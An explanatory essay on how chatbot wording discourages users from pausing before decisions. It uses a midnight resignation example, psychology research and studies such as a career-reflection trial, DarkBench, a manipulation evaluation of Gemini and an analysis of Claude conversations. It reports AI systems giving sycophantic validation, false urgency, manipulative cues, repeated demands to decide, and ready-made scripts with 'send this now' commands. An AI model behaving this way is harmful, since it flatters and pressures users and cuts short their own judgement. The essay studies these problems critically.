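# Chatbot advice that discourages users from pausing to review a decision

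## What a pause does for a decision, and how advice can cut it short

People ask chatbots like ChatGPT for advice on personal decisions, such as whether to send an angry message, leave a job or see a doctor. Besides making a recommendation, a reply hints at whether the matter is settled. Telling a user who is thinking of quitting "you already know the answer" implies that there is nothing left to consider, whereas "check your notice period first" gives them something to look into before they decide.

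Wording that treats a question as settled too early discourages *pause-and-review*, which means stopping before acting on a decision to check facts, weigh alternatives or ask someone else. *Deliberation*, the weighing of options and reasons before a choice, does not require a pause, but it rarely gets far in the few seconds between reading a reply and pressing "send". Psychologists studied how pressure affects deliberation long before chatbots existed.

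### Four kinds of wording

In an invented case, a user pastes a resignation email into a chatbot at midnight and asks whether to send it. Her manager criticised her in front of colleagues that afternoon, she has no other job lined up, and her sister has told her to sleep on it. The chatbot replies: "You're right, and you're going to be fine. Your sister is just being cautious, and a few weeks without pay is no big deal. Send it to your manager tonight, and copy in the whole department so everyone knows why you left."

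| Phrase in the reply | Kind of wording | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| "You're right, and you're going to be fine" | Reassurance | Wording that tells the user they are right or will be fine, so that further checking seems unnecessary |
| "Just being cautious"; "no big deal" | Minimisation | Wording that makes a risk, a doubt or another person's objection seem smaller than the evidence suggests |
| "Send it tonight" | Urgency phrasing | Wording that tells the user to act or decide now |
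| "Copy in the whole department" | Escalation | A rise from turn to turn in the stakes, the certainty or the drastic nature of the proposed step |

"Send it tonight" is also *false urgency*, meaning urgent phrasing that no real deadline or harm from waiting justifies. The user would be no worse off if she sent the email at nine in the morning. The same advice would have been good if her contract had required notice by midnight, so you can't tell from the phrase alone whether the urgency is false. Escalation also depends on context, because you need at least two turns to see it. The user asked about one email to one person, and the reply turned it into a public statement. Over a long conversation, escalation can also happen in steps too small to notice individually.

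Reassurance and minimisation often occur together, and "you're going to be fine" does a little of both. The distinction still matters, because a reply can comfort someone without understating the risk.

"You're right" is also *validation*, meaning wording that approves of the user's feelings, view or plan, whether or not they deserve approval. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than the case warrants. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) sort sycophancy into three types by what the reply goes along with. In the midnight case, informational sycophancy would be agreeing with a mistaken claim about the notice period. Cognitive sycophancy would be agreeing, on her word alone, that the manager acted out of malice, and affective sycophancy would be echoing her fury without qualification.

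The same article, which is conceptual and includes no experiment, compares chatbots with human flatterers. A human flatterer wants something and often flatters in front of other people, who may show their disapproval. A chatbot has no such motive, since its agreeableness comes from training data and design choices, and usually nobody else sees the conversation. The lack of a witness is the most important difference for someone making a decision at midnight, because in a meeting or at a kitchen table somebody else might have objected.

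Sycophancy does not cover all four kinds of wording, though. A chatbot that pushes a hesitant user to choose is hardly flattering her, since it goes against her hesitation. Findings about sycophancy therefore apply most directly to reassurance. They also apply to minimisation when the user is already playing the risk down, but much less to urgency.

### What waiting until morning makes possible

Suppose the user waits until the next day to decide. She may read her contract in the morning and find that a bonus is due in three weeks. If her anger has faded, she can see whether she still wants to leave. She can also ask a colleague who was in the same meeting how the manager's remarks sounded to them.

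She may also notice that she had been choosing between sending and not sending, when she could have asked for a transfer, made a complaint, or looked for another job before giving up this one. Noticing such alternatives is perhaps the easiest benefit of a pause to lose, because a reply that answers only the question "should I send it?" leaves them out.

A pause does not guarantee any of this. Someone can spend the night rehearsing a grievance and wake up angrier, and some people put off for years a resignation they should have sent. But a needless delay is easier to repair than a hasty action. If she holds the email back tonight, she can still send it tomorrow, but she cannot take it back once forty colleagues have read it. When a step is hard to undo and waiting does little harm, even a modest chance of learning something is reason enough to wait a night.

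### How pressure changes thinking

In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) describe the need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. Some people have more of it than others, and circumstances can raise it in anyone. It includes an "urgency" tendency, better known as "seizing", to reach an answer as soon as possible, and a "permanence" tendency, better known as "freezing", to keep that answer for as long as possible. Urgency here is a state of the person, which urgency phrasing might bring on. In a book chapter with the same title, Kruglanski and Webster write that, at a minimum, people process less information when the need is high.

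The midnight user is badly placed to resist the chatbot's advice. Kruglanski's *The Need for Closure*, a short summary of his research, lists time pressure, fatigue, noise and alcohol among the conditions that can make people closed-minded. She is already tired, and "send it tonight" adds a deadline she doesn't actually have.

Experiments support the link between time pressure and the need for closure. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) reports two studies in which time limits changed how negotiators processed information, and a higher need for closure accounted for the change. Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014) used time pressure in the laboratory to induce this need. The negotiators, however, faced an actual time limit, which a chatbot's phrase does not impose. The idea that an instruction to hurry works like a real limit is only an inference, though a natural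 one.

Kruglanski points out that nobody would ever complete a judgement or a decision without some closing of the mind, so he does not treat closure as a defect. The objection to wording that encourages closure therefore has to be about timing, because it invites the user to stop before she has checked things that would have taken little effort to check.

In *Action Phases and Mind-Sets*, Gollwitzer (1990) argues that the important change in how a person thinks comes at the moment of decision. Before then, the person weighs whether a wish is desirable and feasible. This calls for an open and impartial mind, because nobody knows at the outset which information will matter. It also calls for comparing the wish with others. In Gollwitzer's example, the wish to dine in fine restaurants loses some of its appeal next to the wish to buy a house.

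Once the person has decided, they have to plan when, where and how to act, and a different frame of mind suits that task. Doubts now make it harder to start, so the person attends to information that promotes the goal, judges the goal optimistically and disregards other information. Heckhausen, who developed the model with Gollwitzer, called this shift "crossing the Rubicon".

The user had asked whether to act, but parts of the midnight reply answer the planning questions of when ("tonight") and how ("copy in the whole department"). If she starts adding names to the copy line, she is behaving like someone who has already decided. Gollwitzer's account places planning after the decision, so it does not establish that talk of planning can make a person decide early. But Gollwitzer expects people who have formed an intention to respond to hindrances by trying harder or finding a way round them.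 If the reply did lead her to decide early, she might by half past twelve treat the sister's advice as an obstacle, when at eleven o'clock it was still a reason to weigh.

Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller (1990) had people continue the openings of three fairy tales, each about a character torn over a decision. Participants in a deliberating frame of mind had the characters weigh their options more and plan less than participants in a planning frame of mind did. In a second study, people chose between test materials and, either before or after choosing, read deliberating and planning thoughts unrelated to their own task. Those who had not yet chosen remembered more of the deliberating thoughts, while those who had chosen remembered more of the planning ones.

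In *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control*, Gollwitzer (2003) restates a related hypothesis that he and Kinney proposed in 1989. They suggested that people planning how to pursue a chosen goal become unrealistically optimistic about controlling the outcome, while people still deciding can judge their control accurately. If so, someone planning how to leave a salaried job may overestimate their control over what happens after they give up the salary.

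The third account concerns what happens after the decision. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*, distinguish motives by how far a person regards them as her own. From least to most her own, she may act only to meet an outside demand, to avoid guilt or protect her pride, because she values the goal, or because the goal fits with everything else she wants. Deadlines, directives and threats weaken intrinsic motivation, which comes from interest in the activity itself, because they make the reason for acting seem to lie outside the person.

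Ryan and Deci cite a 1994 laboratory experiment by Deci, Eghrari, Patrick and Leone in which participants did a dull task. A meaningful rationale, together with support for autonomy, helped participants accept the task's value as their own. Participants in controlling conditions did this less, and when they did, their acceptance tended to rest on guilt and pride. In other studies that Ryan and Deci review, accepting a behavior's value more fully was associated with better adherence to medication and longer-lasting weight loss.

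Most of that evidence is about things people do repeatedly, such as studying or taking pills. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) explicitly extend it to single choices. They interpret self-determination theory as implying that people are less committed to choices they made under outside pressure. This extension seems reasonable, because she can resign with one click but will live with the decision for months, and during that time it matters whether she thinks of it as hers.

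Ryan and Deci also report in their review that acknowledging a person's feelings strengthens intrinsic motivation, as do choice and opportunities for self-direction. Warm replies are therefore not all suspect. A chatbot can say "That sounds humiliating" without threatening the user's deliberation, but problems start when it goes on to approve of the user's plan as well.

These accounts seem to disagree about how firmly a user will hold a decision made under pressure. Kruglanski and Webster's account implies that a user who seizes an answer will then freeze on it, while Ryan and Deci's reasoning implies that she will hold it loosely. Perhaps both happen at different times. She may defend the decision fiercely while still under pressure and later find that she cannot say why she made it.

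### Putting numbers on an early stop

The drift-diffusion model, a standard mathematical description of choices between two options, shows what an early stop can cost. Picture a marker halfway between two lines, one for "wait" and one for "send". Evidence moves the marker. On average it drifts towards the better option at rate *v*, while noise of size *s* jostles it in both directions. The person decides when the marker touches either line, and the distance from the midpoint to each line is the threshold *a*. Because of the noise, the marker sometimes touches the wrong line first. Two formulas follow:

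error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, a decision with a threshold of 2 takes 3.05 units of time on average and is wrong 12% of the time. Halving the threshold to 1 cuts the average time by about 70%, to 0.92 units, but more than doubles the error rate, to 27%.

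Urgent phrasing such as "send it tonight" corresponds to that lower threshold, because it encourages the user to act on less evidence. Reassurance such as "you're right" corresponds to moving the starting point towards the option she already favours, so that she needs less evidence to confirm it and more to overturn it. If the marker starts halfway between the midpoint and the favoured line, with the threshold back at 2, the results depend on whether her favoured option was the better one.

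| Setting (*v* = 0.5, *s* = 1) | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2, start at the midpoint | 12% | 3.05 |
| Threshold 1, start at the midpoint | 27% | 0.92 |
| Threshold 2, start shifted towards the better option | 3% | 1.74 |
| Threshold 2, start shifted towards the worse option | 36% | 3.15 |

Reassurance makes her both quicker and more accurate if resigning is the right move, but it triples her errors if resigning is wrong. When it is wrong, the average time hardly changes, but the runs that end in a mistake take only 1.67 units. In this model, reassurance is about as good as the chatbot's grounds for giving it, and a chatbot has few grounds when it has heard only one side of a bad afternoon.

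Minimisation makes a mistake seem less serious. Suppose a person sets her threshold to keep the combined loss from waiting and error as low as possible. With the same *v* and *s*, her best threshold is 2 when a mistake is as bad as 22.5 units of waiting, and 1 when it is as bad as 8.7 units. If a chatbot persuades her that a 22.5-unit mistake is only an 8.7-unit one ("no big deal"), she will choose to stop early and believe she has been careful enough.

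No single part of the model corresponds to escalation, because the model covers one choice and escalation involves several. The same reasoning still applies: a mistake does more harm when the step is more drastic, so a more drastic step deserves a higher threshold. The user may instead keep the threshold she set for the milder step.

This example is only an illustration. Psychologists developed the model mainly for judgements that take a second or two, and the values above are unmeasured round numbers. The arithmetic cannot show how far a phrase like "send it tonight" moves anyone's threshold, or whether it moves it at all. The model also leaves out part of what a pause offers. Asking the colleague who was in the meeting would give her better evidence as well as more of it. Better evidence amounts to a higher *v*, and doubling *v* at a threshold of 2 brings errors down to 2%. The model also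 has only two lines, one for each option, so it cannot represent her discovering a third option, the transfer.

### Why a chatbot's question differs from a form's

The midnight reply would probably have less effect if the same words were printed on a worksheet. Decades of experiments on "computers as social actors", which Nass and Moon reviewed in 2000, suggest why. According to a summary by Nepal and colleagues, people treat machines that show conversational cues as if they were people, often while denying it. They are polite to computers, try to make a good impression on them, and answer a question differently when a computer presents it directly than when it appears on a form.

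Flattery from a machine seems to work similarly. Du and colleagues cite studies in which praise from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer, even when they recognised that the praise was insincere or inaccurate. Knowing that the chatbot says such things to everyone may therefore protect the midnight user less than she would expect.

A chatbot differs most clearly from a form when it asks for an answer. Nothing happens if a user leaves a line on a form blank, but when a chatbot ends its reply with "So, are you sending it?", she may feel that she is keeping someone waiting. A turn like this, which asks the user to settle on one option, is a *decision demand*. Nepal and colleagues write that declining to answer feels like declining a person. They use this to explain a correlation in a trial of career reflection, where the participants whom the chatbot pressed most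 often to decide ended up with the most doubt about their careers.

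## Urgent wording and repeated requests to decide

A chatbot can hurry a hesitant user by stating a deadline, telling her to act now, or repeatedly asking her to choose. Researchers have closely studied only the repeated requests, in the trial of career reflection, where they found a correlation. The evidence on deadlines and commands in chatbot advice is even less direct.

### Deadlines, commands and requests to choose

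A stated deadline is a factual claim that the user can check. If the chatbot tells the midnight user that her notice has to reach her manager by twelve, she can look in her contract. If she believes the chatbot without looking, hurrying is sensible given what she believes, even if the deadline is false, because waiting now seems harmful. In the drift-diffusion model, a deadline that makes waiting seem 2.6 times as harmful halves her best threshold, just as "no big deal" did by making a mistake seem smaller.

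A command such as "send it tonight" gives the user nothing to check. She may assume there is a reason for the timing, since people who recommend a time usually have one. The command becomes much less persuasive if she asks "why tonight?", because the chatbot then has to offer a reason she can check.

A chatbot can press a user to decide without mentioning time. If it asks "So, are you sending it?" about an email, the user could still send it next month. The pressure builds when the user answers "I don't know" and the chatbot rephrases the question. The user now has to hesitate a second time, and picking an option is an easy way to make the questions stop. Software that searched replies for words like "now" and "tonight" would not flag this exchange.

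A chatbot can help by asking a user once to choose. People often ask for advice because they are stuck, and having to answer "which would you try first?" may show them that they already know. Asking again after they have declined to choose is different.

### A career programme in two formats

In the trial by Soh, Nepal and colleagues (2026), young adults reflected on their careers either with a chatbot or alone. Nepal and colleagues, a team that includes all four of those researchers, later examined the conversations to explain the trial's results.

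The trial ran twice. Study 1, in May and June 2025, involved 165 university and community college students. For Study 2, in October and November 2025, the researchers recruited 277 people across the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 224 of them completed the full trial. The differences between the groups were statistically significant in Study 2, so most of what follows concerns that study.

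The main programme took ten days. Participants filled in a long survey, then a short one on each of four ordinary days to give a baseline. On each of the next four days, they did one career activity and another short survey. They chose a career goal on the first activity day, and identified an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it on the second. On the third, they planned three concrete steps with dates, and on the fourth, they imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. They then filled in a final survey, and another a month later.

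Participants were randomly assigned to do the activities either in conversation with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or by typing answers into a survey with nearly the same questions in a fixed order. People in both groups wrote about 1,400 words each.

The groups differed slightly at the end. The table gives standardised coefficients, which put outcomes from different questionnaires into comparable units. A value of 0 means no difference.

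| Outcome in Study 2 | Agent users compared with journalers |
|---|---|
| Exploration in depth (examining a chosen direction closely) | −0.08 |
| Identification with commitment (feeling that the choice is one's own) | −0.07 |
| Career commitment-making | −0.07 |
| Commitment making in general | −0.05 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning in life | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
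| Career exploration in breadth, one month later | +0.13 |

Nepal and colleagues call these effects modest. The direction of the effects is still surprising, because an agent that repeatedly asked people to decide left them slightly less decided than a survey did.

Whether that is a bad result depends on what one wants from the programme. Its designers wanted participants to explore their options and then commit to a career path, and by that standard the agent did slightly worse. But one would also expect flexibility and broad exploration from someone still deliberating, and the paper reports those two differences without judging them good or bad. The lower score on exploration in depth is harder to view favourably, since it suggests that agent users examined their chosen direction less closely.

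The trial's paper suggested that people who write alone feel freer and more in charge of their reflections than people who answer to an agent. But the trial measured only how participants fared and did not examine what the agent did to them.

### What the agent did when people hesitated

Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 conversation turns from the two studies, which covered 185 people and 687 sessions. They marked each of the agent's turns for nine kinds of move, including open questions, praise, advice and challenges. A turn counted as a decision demand if it asked the participant to settle on one goal, obstacle, strategy or step to carry forward. They also rated how sure participants sounded about their plans, from 1 for a heavily hedged stance to 5 for a flat statement of intent. A commitment with an explicit condition scored 3.

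Two people independently coded the same 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns. Their agreement on decision demands reached a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then tested a language model on the turns where both people had agreed. It scored 0.85 for decision demands, and they used it to label the rest. A second model labelled the whole set, and the two models agreed well. The counts of decision demands are therefore fairly reliable, but interpreting them is harder.

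In Study 2, the agent made 10.1 decision demands per participant, about 18% of its turns, because its script for each activity directed it to get the participant to settle on something. In 45% of the demands, it also praised or approved of something in the same turn. Nepal and colleagues interpret this as endorsing an option while asking the participant to select it, which makes the question less neutral than it looks.

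Most of these requests to decide had no visible effect on how firmly participants committed to their decisions. Decisions made on request averaged 4.31 for certainty, and volunteered decisions averaged 4.35. Weakly worded commitments made up 10% of the requested decisions and 9% of the volunteered ones.

Participants answered 1,145 demands, and about 175 of their answers (15.3%) were not decisions. Some people said they didn't know, and others combined the options. In one exchange that Nepal and colleagues paraphrase, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying broadly would be more likely to land the participant a better-paid job, and the participant suggested combining both. The agent agreed that this could open more doors, then asked which one the participant would realistically try first. The participant guessed they would reach out for advice first, perhaps the following week.

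"Both" was a good answer, because a person can ask for advice and send applications in the same week. The second question ruled out that answer. It also shows how a friendly reply can combine praise and pressure.

When someone declined to choose, the agent almost always asked again. About 55% of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. The average certainty of these commitments was 3.82, roughly half a point lower than for every other kind of commitment. One in nine exchanges ended with the participant describing obstacles or frustration instead of deciding. One participant later wrote, "For this study I had to choose one direction."

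Nepal and colleagues write that asking again "produced weaker commitments than waiting", but the people who were asked again had just hesitated, and they might have sounded unsure whatever the agent did next. To test whether the second request weakened their commitments, one would compare them with people who hesitated and were left alone, but the agent almost never waited. The average of 3.82 also comes from only about 95 commitments, and it is closer to a firm statement than to a vague one.

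### Whether the demands caused the doubt

The main finding is that, among 107 participants with complete data, those who received more decision demands over the whole four days reported more career doubt in the final survey. The coefficient was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). On this estimate, someone who received one standard deviation more demands than average would end up a quarter of a standard deviation more doubtful than a comparable participant. Nepal and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and each person's initial career doubt.

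The association held after adjusting for the number of sessions a person completed, the time they spent and the number of messages they wrote, so it does not merely reflect that talkative people are asked more questions. It also held when demands were counted per session. When the third day, on which participants planned their steps, was excluded, the association fell to 0.13 and was only just significant (p = 0.04). That day had the most demands and the most questions bundled together by the agent, so part of the association may come from people who found planning hard.

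Of the 32 associations the researchers tested, only this one remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Its adjusted p-value was below 0.001, so luck is a poor explanation. They needed the correction because one or two of 32 tests would come out significant by luck at the usual 5% level.

Hesitation is a better explanation for the link between repeated demands and later doubt. The agent repeated its demand whenever a participant failed to choose, so indecisive people received more demands, and they were also more likely to finish in doubt. The study did not assign the demands at random. Adjusting for doubt at the start helps, but it doesn't account for doubts that arise during the week. For example, a participant might arrive fairly confident about becoming a nurse, then discover on the second day that she has no idea how to pay for the training. That discovery would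 make her hesitate, which would prompt the agent to ask again, and it would also leave her with more doubt at the end of the week than she had at the start.

The results on praise show how easily this can happen. The agent praised doubtful participants more from the outset, so those who received more praise also reported more career doubt. Once the researchers adjusted for initial doubt, this link disappeared and praise predicted none of the outcomes, although it ranged from 24% of the agent's turns for one participant to 73% for another. Every participant received some praise, so the data cannot show how people would have fared with none. For decision demands, most of the association remained after the same adjustment. That supports a causal reading, although the adjustment does not account for indecision that arises during the programme.

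Nepal and colleagues estimate that, to explain the association fully, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of about 2.6 with both the number of demands and the later doubt. A risk ratio of 2.6 means that an outcome is 2.6 times as likely in one group as in another. That would be large for most background factors, but it seems more plausible for indecision, because indecision directly triggers the extra demands.

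If repeated pressure caused the harm, repeated demands should also predict doubt best. Counted separately, they had a coefficient of only 0.12, which was not significant. They made up roughly one in seven demands, so the main result comes largely from first requests, which the journaling survey also included. There were only between one and two repeated demands per person, which makes the estimate noisy. Asking again may still do harm, but the evidence for this is weaker than the main result suggests.

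Study 1 provides little evidence either way. The association was 0.10 among 51 people and far from significant (p = 0.40). This implies a confidence interval of very roughly −0.13 to 0.33, which includes both zero and the effect found in Study 2. The agent in Study 1 also made fewer than half as many demands per person as the agent in Study 2, so participants faced less pressure.

Most other checks found no significant relationship. Before opening the final survey's data on these questions, the researchers predicted in writing that people who received more demands would list more career options as still open and would feel more torn by conflicting advice from others. Neither result was significant. In 48 tests, nothing the agent did on a given day predicted how a participant felt that evening, and nothing in the conversations predicted the results a month later. Career doubt was also an exploratory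 outcome in the original trial, meaning it had not been singled out in advance.

A causal effect of decision demands is plausible, and Nepal and colleagues are right to call it a candidate rather than a proven cause. But it would explain only part of the trial's results. Decision demands predicted doubt, but after correction they did not predict the lower commitment that the trial also found among agent users. The lower commitment may be due to something all the agent conversations shared, such as having to answer to a conversational partner.

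An experiment could settle this fairly easily. Each time a participant hesitated, researchers could randomly choose whether the agent asked again or accepted the hesitation and moved on, so the two groups would differ only in how the agent responded.

### Later doubt and time spent thinking

Even a proven effect on doubt would not show that the agent cut anyone's deliberation short. Participants reported their doubt in the final survey, after the last activity. The platform recorded the time of every message, but Nepal and colleagues used those records to measure sessions and time on task, not how long a person thought before answering a demand. The trial also did not measure whether participants looked anything up or talked to someone before committing themselves.

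Doubt can be a good sign. A participant who settles on accounting because the agent presses for an answer, then has misgivings two days later, has resumed the deliberation that the question interrupted. Participants sounded more certain as the conversations went on, with average certainty rising from 4.11 in the first turn of a session to 4.32 in the last. The demands for an answer may have produced decisions that felt firm at the time but less convincing later. This would fit Ryan and Deci's account of choices made under outside pressure, but the data do not track individual decisions from the conversation to the survey.

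*Is That Clear?* (2026) comes closer to measuring review. Its participants judged answers from a language model, some of which broke a required constraint. Participants who first answered clarifying questions from the model spent less time reviewing its replies, though they did not consult the sources any less. Their whole evaluation took 0.73 times as long as that of participants who were asked no such questions (p = 0.024).

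People who had answered questions about the task spent about as long reviewing faulty replies as sound ones, so there is no sign that they slowed down when something was wrong. A shorter review is no loss if people know what to look for, and answering the questions may well help with that. But perhaps people also trust a reply more when they have helped to specify it.

Clarifying questions differ from demands for a decision because they are about what the user needs and come before the model's answer. The result still shows that a chatbot's questions can change how long people spend checking, and that researchers can time this. Nobody seems to have timed how long people spend checking after a demand such as "So, are you sending it?"

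### The missing test of urgent wording

An experimenter could isolate the effect of urgent wording by giving two groups the same advice with the same reasons, adding "do it tonight" to only one version, and recording how long people waited, what they checked and whether they asked anyone. No such experiment on chatbot advice has turned up so far, though one may well exist. Existing benchmarks and evaluations are related but don't measure this effect.

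*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into doing something they did not intend, such as fake countdown timers on shopping websites. Each chatbot receives 660 prompts, and other language models judge its replies for six patterns, including sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. Across 14 models, an average of 48% of replies showed the pattern being tested for.

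Kran and colleagues leave false urgency out of the six patterns they test for because chatbots rarely use countdowns or time-limited offers. They leave out fake scarcity for a similar reason. This is fair for urgency of that kind, but a chatbot can also create urgency with wording such as "send it tonight", and commands such as "do this now" do occur in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The test also takes only one reply to each prompt, so it could not detect a chatbot that asks the user again to decide after they have hesitated.

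A larger evaluation, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), does count false urgency. It included nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which researchers had told to argue for one side. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but didn't mention those techniques and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

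A language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. False urgency or scarcity was less common than appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt, which were the three most common cues.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulation does not consistently predict its success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two versions, even though one used manipulative cues more than three times as often. Counting instances of false urgency may therefore not be a reliable way to measure its harm.

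The evaluation does not show what effect false urgency has by itself, because the researchers changed the model's whole set of instructions and the eight cues were mixed with ordinary arguments. The researchers also looked for associations between the cues and what participants did, but a model may produce urgent phrases when a conversation is going badly or a user is already wavering. The decision demands present the same problem, because the user's state partly determines what the chatbot says next.

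*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) isolates an urgency cue, but the recipients were language models, which negotiated with each other under a time limit. In one version, each turn began with the time remaining. In another, it began with a reminder that the deadline was approaching and an instruction to "act with urgency", without stating the time left. The models reached agreement more often with the reminder than with the countdown, both across all time limits combined and at 360 seconds, where the difference was highly significant.

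A phrase with no information about time affected the models more than accurate information about time did. The same may not hold for people, who feel time passing without a reminder at every turn. The design would still be useful for studying people, because it keeps the message format the same and changes only whether the message states a fact about the deadline or just gives an instruction to hurry.

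### What studies of time pressure can add

The best available evidence on how urgency affects people comes from studies without chatbots. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) describes a tendency to do urgent tasks before important ones that sensible reasons do not explain. Such reasons are that the important task may be harder or further from completion, the urgent one may pay off sooner and more certainly, or the person may intend to do both in turn.

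Suppose two equally easy jobs pay £5 and £6, and you have time for only one. The £5 job closes in ten minutes, while the £6 job stays open until tomorrow. The earlier deadline is no reason to accept less money, but it would draw some people to the £5 job anyway.

ATD (2018), an American association for people who train employees, attributes this to an "illusion of expiration" and compares it to advertisements that tell shoppers to buy while supplies last. In the same article, Zhu's own explanation is that people think so much about the time frame that they forget the outcome.

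The midnight user faces a similar pair of tasks. "Send it tonight" sets a deadline for the email, but she has no deadline for reading her contract or ringing her sister. If the effect carries over, she will send the email first, and she won't be able to take it back after reading the contract.

However, the mere urgency effect is weak evidence about how people decide whether to resign, because it concerns which of two tasks a person takes up, and resigning is a different kind of choice. A user can also ignore the word "tonight". Some people may even react against a chatbot that tells them to hurry, and pause for longer.

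Removing time pressure also has drawbacks. According to the news site Medical Xpress (2018), a second paper by the same Johns Hopkins researcher found that a distant deadline can make a task seem harder than it is, so that people put it off or give up. Someone who has meant to see a doctor for a year may be helped more by being told "ring them today" than by another list of considerations.

If Zhu is right that urgency works by keeping people from thinking about outcomes, "send it tonight" should do less harm if the chatbot also tells the user what she stands to lose, such as her salary while she looks for another job. Researchers could easily test this by comparing replies with and without a sentence about that loss.

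## Scripts and commands in real conversations, and later regret

Suppose the midnight user hasn't written a resignation email yet and asks the chatbot for one. Seconds later she has four polite paragraphs and a subject line. The chatbot says nothing about timing, but it has made resigning much easier, because all she has left to do is press "send".

If she wrote the email herself, she would need to know her notice period to give a last working day. To give a reason, she would have to put the afternoon into words, and "he criticised me in a meeting" may seem a weak reason once she has typed it. Second thoughts often come at this stage, which a finished script lets her skip. Someone reading a draft also naturally asks whether it sounds right, and she can answer "yes" to that without having decided whether she wants to resign.

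There is good evidence that chatbots write scripts for users and that users send them, but nobody seems to have measured how many second thoughts these scripts prevent.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation risks leaving someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

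To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations in this sample. Language models did the reading, in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests to fix code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. If a rating was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.
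3. The larger model summarised what Claude and the user had done.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model wrote a paragraph describing each group. The quotations in these paragraphs illustrate what people wrote but are not their exact words.

The researchers compared Opus's ratings with those of one person on 50 other conversations, using seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is easy to reach on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would achieve it for everything except "severe". Action distortion was among the harder things to rate. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screening step threw out about 12% of those that should have counted as moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

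### Potential and actualised distortion

Sharma and colleagues explain their three kinds of distortion with a person deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | A chatbot leads her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species |
| Value-judgement distortion | She knows the facts, but the conversation pushes her into putting economic needs first, against what she cares about |
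| Action distortion | She wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so she has a chatbot write her public comment, and the comment does not express her position |

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for distortion. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands their own health. That creates a potential for harm even if the doctor behaves well. Similarly, a conversation in which a user asks Claude what to do at every turn can get a high rating even if the advice is excellent and no one comes to harm.

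The rating for actions depends mainly on how much the user hands over and how much is at stake. One of the researchers' examples of a mild case is asking whether to send an email now or wait until morning, which is almost exactly the midnight user's question. A case is typically moderate when the user asks Claude what to do three or more times in a conversation and gets a specific answer each time. It is severe when the user has handed over major life decisions or can hardly act without asking.

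A conversation counts as *actualised* action distortion only if it contains evidence that the user did something because of Claude, and that they regret it, resent it or recognise that it did not reflect their own judgement. A stated intention, such as "I'm going to send it", is not enough.

### What Claude wrote and what users did with it

Among 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, the most common mechanism was a complete script. Claude also often made a choice for the user or wrote a plan of action. Direct commands were less common, but frequent enough that the researchers made them a category. Personal relationships were the most common subject, and careers and money also came up often.

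In one group of severe cases, Claude wrote romantic messages for users in conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It supplied the exact wording, emojis and timing instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" and "send at 18h". Users sent the texts with few or no changes and came straight back to ask what to say next. In another group, which covered breakup messages, job applications and legal documents, Claude used phrases like "send this" and "do this now", and users replied "perfect" or "I'll send this". Some wrote that they could not think for themselves.

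When a chatbot tells a user to wait four hours before sending a text, the delay is usually meant to affect the recipient. It also gives the user time to reconsider, but the instruction doesn't suggest doing so, and the text is already finished.

"Do this now" is urgency phrasing, but the paper does not count it separately or report how often the user faced a real deadline. In one group of severe cases, phrases like "send this now" appeared in conversations about anything from workplace messages to medication and life-threatening situations, so some of those users may have been right to hurry.

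The researchers used a rating model to select these conversations, and its instructions list "Right now, you should..." as a warning sign and use "Perfect, I'll send this" in an example of a moderate case. Conversations with such wording were therefore more likely to enter the sample of 13,172. Finding the wording there confirms that it occurs in real advice, but not that it is common in advice generally.

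The ranking of mechanisms is also approximate. A model read 235 descriptions of groups of conversations, and the researchers weighted each description by the size of its group. If a description mentioned commands, every conversation in that group counted towards commands. The gap between scripts and commands is probably real, but precise percentages would mean little.

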